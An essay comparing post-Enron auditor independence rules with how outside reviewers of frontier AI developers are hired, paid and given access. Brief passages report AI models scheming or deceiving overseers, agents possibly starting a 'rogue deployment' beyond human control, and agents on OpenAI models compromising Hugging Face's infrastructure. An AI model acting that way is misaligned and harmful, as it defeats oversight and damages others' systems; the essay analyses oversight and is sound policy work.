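# Auditor independence rules from financial accounting, applied to the reviewers of AI systems

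## Auditor independence after Enron, and who reviews AI developers

Auditor independence requires the accountant who examines a company's financial statements to have no tie to the company that could bias their judgement. The idea is old, but its present American form dates largely from 2000 to 2003, when regulators and Congress limited what an audit firm may sell to a company it audits, what it may own in that company, and how long the same people may stay on the audit. The companies that build the most capable AI models now raise a similar problem. They make safety claims that outsiders want checked, but the organisations able to check them often depend on the developers for access, money or models. Accountants have long tried to manage this kind of dependence, and have sometimes failed badly.

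### What an audit is, and who pays for it

Every year the managers of a listed company prepare financial statements, which show what the company owns and owes, what it earned, and where its cash came from and went. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm tests those statements. Its staff compare samples of entries with contracts and invoices, ask banks to confirm balances, count stock in warehouses and question the managers' estimates. The firm then signs an opinion on whether the statements fairly present the company's position under accepted accounting principles. The opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee, because auditors check only samples and a fraudster can forge the supporting documents.

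Shareholders, pension savers, banks, bondholders, and suppliers deciding whether to extend credit rely on the auditor's opinion, and most of them will never see the company's books. The company pays for the audit itself because federal securities law generally requires companies that sell shares to the American public to file statements certified by an independent accountant. Scattered investors would struggle to hire an auditor together, since each would rather let the others pay, and charging the company spreads the cost across all the shareholders. The company also benefits, because investors lend and buy on better terms when they trust the figures. However, this arrangement means that the auditor's income comes from the company it is examining.

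The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, explained the purpose of auditor independence in *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule it adopted in late 2000. Auditors should be willing to decide a question against the interests of the client's management, or even of their own firm, and investors should be able to believe that they do. Objectivity is a state of mind that outsiders can rarely observe, so the SEC requires independence both in fact and in appearance. It judges appearance by what a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude.

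### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was an energy company based in Houston and, by the time it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, the seventh largest listed company in the United States. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the "Big Five" accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Roughly $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had overtaken audit fees only the year before.

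Some of Andersen's consulting concerned transactions that it then had to audit. The clearest case is a set of four deals called the Raptors, which Enron used to keep losses on its falling investments out of its income statement. For each Raptor, Enron arranged the creation of a separate company that promised to cover those losses. A partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer put $30 million into each company. With Andersen's agreement, Enron treated that money as independent outside capital, which allowed it to keep the company off its own books. But the partnership got its $30 million back within six months, with about $10 million of profit. What remained in the company was mostly a claim on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

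The Raptors hid almost $1 billion of losses in a year. They could work only while Enron's share price held up, and the price fell. In September 2001 Andersen changed its mind about the accounting. The next month Enron ended the Raptors, took a $710 million charge against earnings and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and within weeks it was bankrupt. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which came from an inquiry by Enron's own directors, says Andersen had billed about $1.3 million for Raptor work and $5.7 million for advice on two other groups of off-the-books entities, LJM and Chewco. The inquiry itself had an awkward tie to the Raptors, because Winokur had chaired the board's Finance Committee, which reviewed them when management first presented them.

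Enron called the combination of roles an "integrated audit" and considered it an advantage. Robert Jaedicke, an emeritus dean of Stanford's business school who chaired the board's Audit Committee for more than ten years, said Enron benefited from having Andersen help design its most complex transactions from the start. One director, Lord Wakeham, had worried that Andersen might be too close to management, but no director told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations of any worry that the firm might be auditing its own work. The Audit Committee asked Andersen every year whether it was independent. When a senator asked Jaedicke if any auditor had ever answered no, he said that one who did "would not last very long".

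Senate investigators found that Andersen had expressed many misgivings internally while going along with Enron's accounting. In March 2001, shortly after Andersen's chief executive visited Enron's headquarters, the firm removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his oversight role on the Enron account at Enron's request. Andersen's failure was therefore at least partly a failure to act on problems it had seen, which independence rules try to prevent.

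It is harder to settle how much the consulting money mattered. In July 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) still treated it as an open question whether extensive consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. According to the magazine CFO, the firm's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, argued in its defence that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and Enron brought in a fraction of one per cent of its fees. Enron's $52 million was about half of one per cent, but the share of firm-wide fees is the wrong measure for the partner who runs the account, because that partner's standing in the firm may rest on a single client.

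The size of the audit fee is a second reason to doubt that consulting explains everything. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002) compared Enron's $25 million with an average of $9 million among companies in the Dow Jones index and $3 million at nine large energy companies. Enron's complexity presumably explains part of that gap, but even without any consulting work, Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose.

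Andersen's handling of documents destroyed the firm. Its policy was to keep a central file of final work papers and throw away drafts and notes. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* summarises prosecutors' evidence showing that many employees did not know the policy and that the Enron team in particular had followed it poorly. On 12 October 2001, with Enron's troubles about to become public, an e-mail reminded staff of the policy, and the team began to follow it much more vigorously. The government estimated that Andersen destroyed two tons of Enron papers, according to *Thumbs Up To Document Retention Policies In Arthur Andersen* in the law firm newsletter Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS. The shredding stopped in November, after the SEC served a subpoena.

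Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction of justice in June. Clients had been leaving since the indictment, and at the end of August Andersen gave up auditing public companies. The firm, which had employed some 85,000 people worldwide, had in practice ceased to exist. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the Court that the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The courts never had to decide whether the audit had been honest, so the case doesn't settle the question that the later independence rules address.

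### The structure that followed

The American independence rules are only partly a response to Enron. The SEC adopted its general standard a year before the bankruptcy, because consulting was outgrowing auditing at the accounting firms. Management advisory and similar services brought the Big Five more than $15 billion in 1999, about half their revenue, up from 13 per cent in 1981. Revenue from these services had grown by 26 per cent a year since 1993, while audit revenue grew by 9 per cent. Still, only 4.6 per cent of the firms' SEC audit clients paid more for advisory services than for the audit in 1999, apparently including Enron.

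After receiving almost 3,000 comment letters, the SEC decided not to ban all consulting for audit clients. It restricted certain services and gave firms time to adjust. Firms had until August 2002, eight months after Enron failed, to comply with the restriction on internal audit work, which Andersen had been doing for Enron.

The standard sits in Rule 2-01 of the Commission's Regulation S-X. An accountant is not independent if he or she cannot exercise objective and impartial judgement on all the issues in the audit, or if a reasonable investor with knowledge of the facts would conclude as much. Specific prohibitions follow, on shareholdings, loans, employment, business relationships, fees and services. For everything that the prohibitions do not foresee, an introductory note to the rule tells accountants what the Commission will look at first. Does the relationship or service

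- create a mutual or conflicting interest between the accountant and the client,
- put accountants in the position of auditing their own work,
- make them act as management or as an employee of the client, or
- make them advocates for the client?

The Commission had planned to put these four questions in the rule itself, but moved them to the note after commenters complained that they were too general to apply to particular cases. That generality is their main advantage for anyone applying the rules to another field, because a question about checking one's own work makes sense outside accounting, while a ban on bookkeeping services mostly does not. Andersen's Raptor work fails the second question on almost any reading, and an "integrated audit" with the auditor involved in the client's daily business comes close to failing the third.

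Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, writing much of the SEC's approach into statute. Until then, auditors had largely policed themselves, with large firms reviewing one another's work. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC's supervision that sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. The Act also made a committee of independent directors, rather than management, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

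The SEC implemented the Act's independence provisions in 2003 with *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. The release revised the list of services an auditor may not sell to an audit client and required the audit committee to approve the remaining ones in advance. It also limited how long partners may stay on an account, required certain members of the audit team to wait a year before taking senior posts at the client, and required public disclosure of fees. Under one provision, which reads like a reply to Berardino, an auditor loses its independence if an audit partner is paid for selling the client services other than audit, review and attest work. The rule therefore covers the individual partner's incentive as well as the firm's.

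Outside the United States many accountants work under the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, which is built around threats to objectivity. It names five:

| Threat | What it means |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the accountant's judgement |
| Self-review | The accountant relies on earlier work by the same person or firm without properly evaluating it |
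| Advocacy | The accountant promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic or too accepting |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively |

Accountants must identify a threat, judge how serious it is, and then remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn the work down. The five threats overlap heavily with the SEC's four questions, but none of those questions is specifically about familiarity or intimidation. American law deals with these two mainly through other rules, such as moving partners off an account and taking away management's power to dismiss the auditor. Enron suggests that any list of threats should include both. Lord Wakeham worried about familiarity, and the removal of Carl Bass shows a client getting rid of an auditor it found inconvenient.

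### Regulators reopen the rules

By late 2026 the SEC and the PCAOB had both started work that could lead to changes in their auditor independence rules, but neither had made or formally proposed any in this round of review. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in December 2025 that AI was putting increasing pressure on auditor independence and that his office was starting to explore whether the framework needed updating (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*). He also pointed to private equity firms buying into audit firms, which gives auditors new owners with investments of their own.

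Hohl later described a plan in stages, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). His staff would update the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of frequently asked questions last updated in June 2019, and work with the PCAOB to align the Board's independence rules with the Commission's. The Commission might then revisit Rule 2-01 itself, but would not propose changes before 2027.

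The PCAOB is further along. When it began work in 2003, it adopted the profession's existing ethics and independence standards as a temporary measure, and parts of them are still in force. "They don't need their own rules," Hohl said of the Board at a conference in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its staff is considering whether to keep those standards in their current form, given the overlap with Rule 2-01, and is preparing a proposal for the Board to consider in the first quarter of 2027.

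SEC Chief Accountant Hohl denies that this would weaken the rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that he said in June, "Nothing could be further from the truth." As a reason for the review, he said an audit committee had told him that independence restrictions left its company with no choice of auditor, because only the largest firms can serve a multinational. Whether repealing the PCAOB's old standards would loosen the rules depends on where those standards go further than Rule 2-01, and nobody can judge that until a text exists.

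The wider trend toward looser rules is clearer. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most listed companies from another Sarbanes-Oxley requirement, that an outside auditor test their internal financial controls. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* cites the SEC's estimate that about 81 per cent of reporting companies would be exempt, though they make up only about 6.5 per cent of the market by the value of publicly held shares. The accounting rules used as a model for AI may therefore soon change.

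### The reviewers of AI developers

AI auditing is not yet a profession in the way accounting is. A small, mixed group of organisations does the work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do without human help, especially how long a task they can complete, to judge whether they could become dangerous on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, checks whether models scheme by hiding their aims, deceiving their overseers or behaving differently when they suspect a test. Transluce builds tools, many of them AI models themselves, for finding and explaining unexpected behaviour in other models. Goodfire, a company, works on interpretability, which means studying the computations inside a model to try to explain why it acts as it does.

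Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute examines, among other things, how far models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can break the safeguards. The United States has a counterpart within its national standards agency. Commercial assurance firms mostly look at products and controls that business customers care about, and less at whether the next model could escape human control. UL Solutions has long tested and certified consumer and industrial products, and the AI Underwriting Company pairs a standard for AI agents with insurance against their failures.

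*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to turn this into something like an audit profession. Brundage, who earlier worked at OpenAI, is at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so the proposal comes partly from the people it would govern. They have practical knowledge, and also an interest in there being more audits. "Frontier" covers systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

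Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the reviewer must take on trust. At the lowest level, the reviewer relies on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. They place the best current practice at this level and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second level requires more access, relies less on the developer's statements and covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They want the leading companies to reach this level soon. At the highest level, a reviewer could rule out material deception by the developer, but Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

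They borrow their independence rules openly from accounting. They ask for disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a friendly reviewer, waiting periods for people who move between reviewers and developers in either direction, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise auditors. Current practice, by their account, is far from this. Most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer grants further access, it is usually under an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

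The comparison with accounting is weak in one respect: AI reviewers mostly have to judge future behaviour, while financial auditors mostly compare past transactions with principles that accountants have debated and written down for decades. An AI reviewer may have to judge whether a model will deceive its operators once it is doing real work, or whether safeguards will withstand an attack that nobody has tried. The methods are still being invented, often by the people who apply them, and AI systems keep changing, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

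Financial auditors also make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a company will survive the year, and the Raptors depended on a similar guess about Enron's share price. But in 2001 Andersen could still compare its earlier treatment of the Raptors with accepted accounting principles and find that it did not comply. An AI reviewer who was too lenient last year will seldom face such a clear test, because much of the standard available for judging the review is the developer's own safety policy.

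## Who hires, pays and admits the reviewer

Andersen's audit fee alone gave it a reason not to upset Enron. Any auditor paid by its client has some version of this problem. In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo gave an influential explanation of why such auditors are ever strict. In her model, the profit an auditor expects from a client is a reason to please that client, but the profit it expects from its other clients is a reason not to. The model fits AI reviewers awkwardly, because some of them take no money from developers but still need a developer to give them access.

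### What honesty costs an auditor

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's reasoning. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Competing firms bid less than the first year's cost, hoping to make up the loss afterwards. Once a firm has the job, it can do the audit more cheaply than any rival and charge somewhat more than the work costs. That surplus lasts only as long as the client stays, so a client that can leave has influence over its auditor even if nobody mentions leaving.

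The auditor's other clients give it a reason to report a client's misstatements. They buy an audit partly because investors believe it. If investors learn that the auditor hid a misstatement for one client, its opinion is worth less to all the others, and some will switch auditors. DeAngelo treats the profit expected from these clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught. Large audit firms have more to forfeit, so she expects them to be more independent.

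Suppose a client brings its auditor $2 million of profit a year for the next five years, worth about $7.6 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The auditor finds a serious misstatement and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that reporting it would lose the client, so reporting has an expected cost of $3.8 million. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 20 per cent chance that the truth comes out. If exposure would cost $15 million in lost clients and damages, the expected cost of silence is only $3 million, and the auditor is better off financially keeping quiet. If exposure would cost $30 million, the expected cost is $6 million, and the auditor is better off reporting. The break-even cost of exposure is about $19 million.

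More generally, an auditor is better off being honest when *q* × *L* is greater than *d* × *V*. Here *q* is the chance that a cover-up comes to light, *L* is the auditor's loss if it does, *d* is the chance that an adverse report loses the client, and *V* is the present value of the client's business. Many of the accounting rules affect one of these quantities. For example, limits on consulting reduce *V*, and PCAOB inspections should raise *q*.

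Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditing has a significant learning curve, which DeAngelo needs to explain where the surplus comes from. The calculation above holds even without a learning curve, since it requires only that the client be profitable for some reason. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) also relies on the general idea, and treats the spread of fee income across many clients as the key private incentive for good work.

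There is some evidence that reputation can outweigh the fear of losing a big client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how client size affects auditors' decisions in local offices, where one client can matter a lot. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, a warning that the company may not survive the next year. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments managers can use to make earnings look better. Presumably a large client's collapse attracts more lawsuits and publicity, so *L* grows with *V*.

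Andersen is a counterexample to DeAngelo's argument, since it had one of the largest bonds in the profession and forfeited all of it. A likely reason is that DeAngelo treats the auditor as a single decision-maker, while a real firm consists of partners with their own careers. Exposure damaged the whole firm, but losing Enron as a client would have hurt mostly the Houston partners.

For AI reviewers, *q* and *L* are probably both low. If a reviewer passes a dangerous model, outsiders may never find out, because most of the evidence stays inside the developer. Even a harmful incident won't necessarily prove that the review was careless. A discredited reviewer might lose donors and public trust, but only a few developers give it access, and some of them might not mind its reputation for leniency.

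### Bias that nobody intends

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows the accounts are wrong and decides whether to say so. But a client can also get a favourable opinion from an auditor who is trying to be fair. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave people the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. People on the seller's side valued the company more highly than people on the buyer's side. The gap remained when the experimenters asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, so the participants apparently believed their slanted figures.

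Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore had described a similar result with professionals in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 auditors from a large firm five ambiguous accounting cases. Half the auditors imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half imagined working for another company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts complied with accounting principles.

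These were short exercises with imaginary clients. Nobody risked a lawsuit and no second partner checked the work, so the exercises are a poor guide to the size of the bias in a real audit. A real auditor also spends years with a client, which could make the bias worse. If the bias is real, it limits deterrence, because fear of exposure restrains an auditor who knows she is hiding something but not one who sincerely finds the client's estimate reasonable.

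The bias also depends on ambiguous evidence, which is common in AI reviews. When a model gives a false answer in a test, it can be very hard to tell whether the model was trying to deceive or was confused. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may choose the more favorable explanation without realizing it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most useful test of changing who hires and pays an auditor comes from outside accounting. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with 473 of these plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central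 pool, and had engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (small particles of soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Their more honest reports also led plants to reduce their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

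The experiment doesn't establish that the company under review should never pay, because no group of plants received central payment alone. Auditors paid from the pool might still have invented readings to save the trip if nobody rechecked them. Regular rechecks might also have kept auditors honest even if the plants had kept paying them. In DeAngelo's terms, the researchers reduced *d* and raised *q* at the same time. To separate the effects, they would have needed one group with only central payment and another with only rechecks.

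The rechecks would be the hardest part of the package to copy for AI. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney, but a second AI reviewer would need access to the same model, training records and internal tools. Even with that access, two careful reviewers might still disagree about what a result meant.

### The accounting safeguards

Under American law, a company still pays for its own audit, but the rules are meant to limit management's control over the money. The auditor reports to the independent directors on the audit committee, so an executive who dislikes a finding can complain to them but can't end the contract alone.

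An AI developer could similarly let independent directors choose its reviewers and settle disputes over what to publish. This would help when managers in a hurry to release a model want a lenient review, but it would help less when the whole company gains from leniency.

 

An audit committee represents shareholders, the people false accounts hurt most directly. A dangerous model mostly threatens people who own no shares in the developer, so directors have weaker reasons to protect them. Enron's audit committee was made up of outside directors, but it asked few difficult questions.

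Rule 2-01 forbids auditors from accepting contingent fees, which depend on the result of the work, from audit clients. A reviewer who earned a bonus whenever a model passed would plainly break this rule. Non-cash rewards are harder to classify. Anthropic sorts its outside reviewers into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic may only be checking whether the reviewer is competent and discreet, and nothing suggests that the extra access and rights depend on a favorable review. Still, SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic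 will read it before deciding.

After Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC also barred a company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor. Its examples of improper pressure include threatening to cancel a contract over an accounting dispute and seeking the removal of a partner who objects. The second is close to what happened to Carl Bass. AI reviewers are still asking for comparable protection. In September 2026 they published a letter listing minimum conditions for their work, including protection from retaliation, and more than 200 researchers have signed it, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

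Some accounting rules also limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one audit client, though Rule 2-01 sets no percentage. Britain's Ethical Standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10 per cent of the firm's fees. The limit for unlisted companies is 15 per cent. The International Code sets a threshold of 15 per cent for listed companies and other public-interest entities. A firm that exceeds it for two years running must tell the client's board and arrange for an outside accountant to review the audit, and after five years it normally has to resign.

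An AI reviewer that depends on developers' fees would struggle to meet either limit. If its only clients were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and they paid equal amounts, each would provide 25 per cent of its income. To keep all four on equal fees, the reviewer would have to earn at least 60 per cent of its income elsewhere under the 10 per cent limit, and at least 40 per cent under the 15 per cent limit. If it worked only for frontier developers, it would need at least ten equal clients under the 10 per cent limit and seven under the 15 per cent limit. Few reviewers could find that many companies near the frontier willing to admit them.

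A large assurance firm such as UL Solutions would not have this problem, because most of its income comes from other industries. A strict limit would therefore shift work from small specialists such as Apollo Research to big general firms. The outside review in the International Code seems to suit a young field better than an outright ban, provided somebody qualified is available to do it.

### Dependence without fees

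METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It would pass any test based on fees, and would be close to an ideal reviewer if money were the only source of pressure.

For the pilot project described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make one highly robust against efforts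 to stop it.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. But any participant could leave silently until that participant had approved METR's use of its non-public information. Participants could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions.

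Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. It is more troubling that a company could withdraw without readers being told. Readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined, disliked what METR was finding and left. If the company with the worst results could leave unnoticed, the published findings might make the industry look safer than it was. Accounting rules have long required disclosure when a company changes its auditor. A listed American company must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account.

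Reviewers faced similar pressure after a real incident. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The two organisations changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

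This motive is more public-spirited than an auditor's fear of losing income, because METR could reasonably believe that a slightly softer report now will get the public better information later. The developer benefits from the softer report whatever the motive. In DeAngelo's model, *V* would then be the value of continued access, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models may value that access more than an accounting firm values any one client's fees.

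### The agreements of October and November 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let reviewers work inside the company. The negotiations were tense. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what reviewers could publish. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's position had begun to change. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports.

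Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's consent, subject to redactions in narrow categories that both sides agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic normally withholds details of its models' architecture from the reviewers because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic also separates the six from METR colleagues who work with it on other projects.

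OpenAI announced separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at some length. They can be set beside METR's terms at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
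| Right to object | May say publicly whether a redaction was justified | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI approves staff in advance |
| Publishing what staff say | Subject to the same redaction categories | Needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof |
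| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |

The restrictions on staff are the most important difference. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system often fails, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Such a rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken. Financial auditors also look for evidence beyond what staff tell them, but they decide for themselves when they have enough. Apollo's main protection is that it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

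An employee outside the approved list may still approach Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Few people would report a problem under those conditions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no reviewer can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that reviewers can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

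The other three agreements are narrow in different ways. METR will study misaligned behaviour in a single large training run and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each reviewer and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate.

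OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but these terms fall well short of that. They still allow much more than public testing would. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what reviewers may receive, which includes source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the task. Mowshowitz welcomes the work because of this access, but points out that none of the four reviewers will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. If a client could remove a whole subject from a financial audit, the auditor would have to qualify its opinion or refuse to give one.

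Anthropic's terms are better for METR, but the right to publish without a veto has limits. In November METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which was separate from the embedded scheme and began before it. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much more detail METR could give in its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

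The second argument is serious, because publishing the details could increase the risk METR was measuring. But readers can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A third party with access to the full text could judge such disputes, but neither company's published terms seem to provide for one.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority and have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

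### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make reviewers less dependent on the companies they review. Insurers, an industry fund and a public body are the main candidates to pay reviewers in place of those companies.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposed licensing schemes under which developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, and recommends mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it should want a reviewer who finds problems. The insurer can also raise the premium or refuse cover, and if the law requires insurance, a developer can't easily keep the insurer's reviewer out.

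Mandatory insurance works best for ordinary losses. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for research into the larger disaster. It also covers only harm that a court would hold the developer liable for, and it has hardly any past disasters to base a premium on. Insurers might compete for a handful of very large customers by asking fewer questions. An insurer also needs to know the results of a review but has no particular reason to publish them. Mandatory insurance would therefore need a separate duty to disclose review results, and probably some public cover for catastrophes.

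In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) prefer a common fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the reviewers. No developer could then punish a reviewer by withholding its fee, and reviewers' budgets would grow with the industry.

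The weak point is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial money. If contributions are voluntary, a large contributor can put pressure on the fund instead of the reviewer by threatening to stop paying. A compulsory levy would solve this, and the PCAOB is a precedent, since the law requires listed companies and broker-dealers to fund it through fees. But a levy would not improve reviewers' access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and three months later it was still working at OpenAI within a narrower scope than it had proposed.

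A public body could address both problems if the law let it assign reviewers and required developers to admit them. This arrangement is the closest to the one in Gujarat. Reviewers with a legal right of entry would not have to offer a silent exit, and they would have less reason to please the developer if they expected their next assignment from the public body. The body could also send a second team to repeat part of the work.

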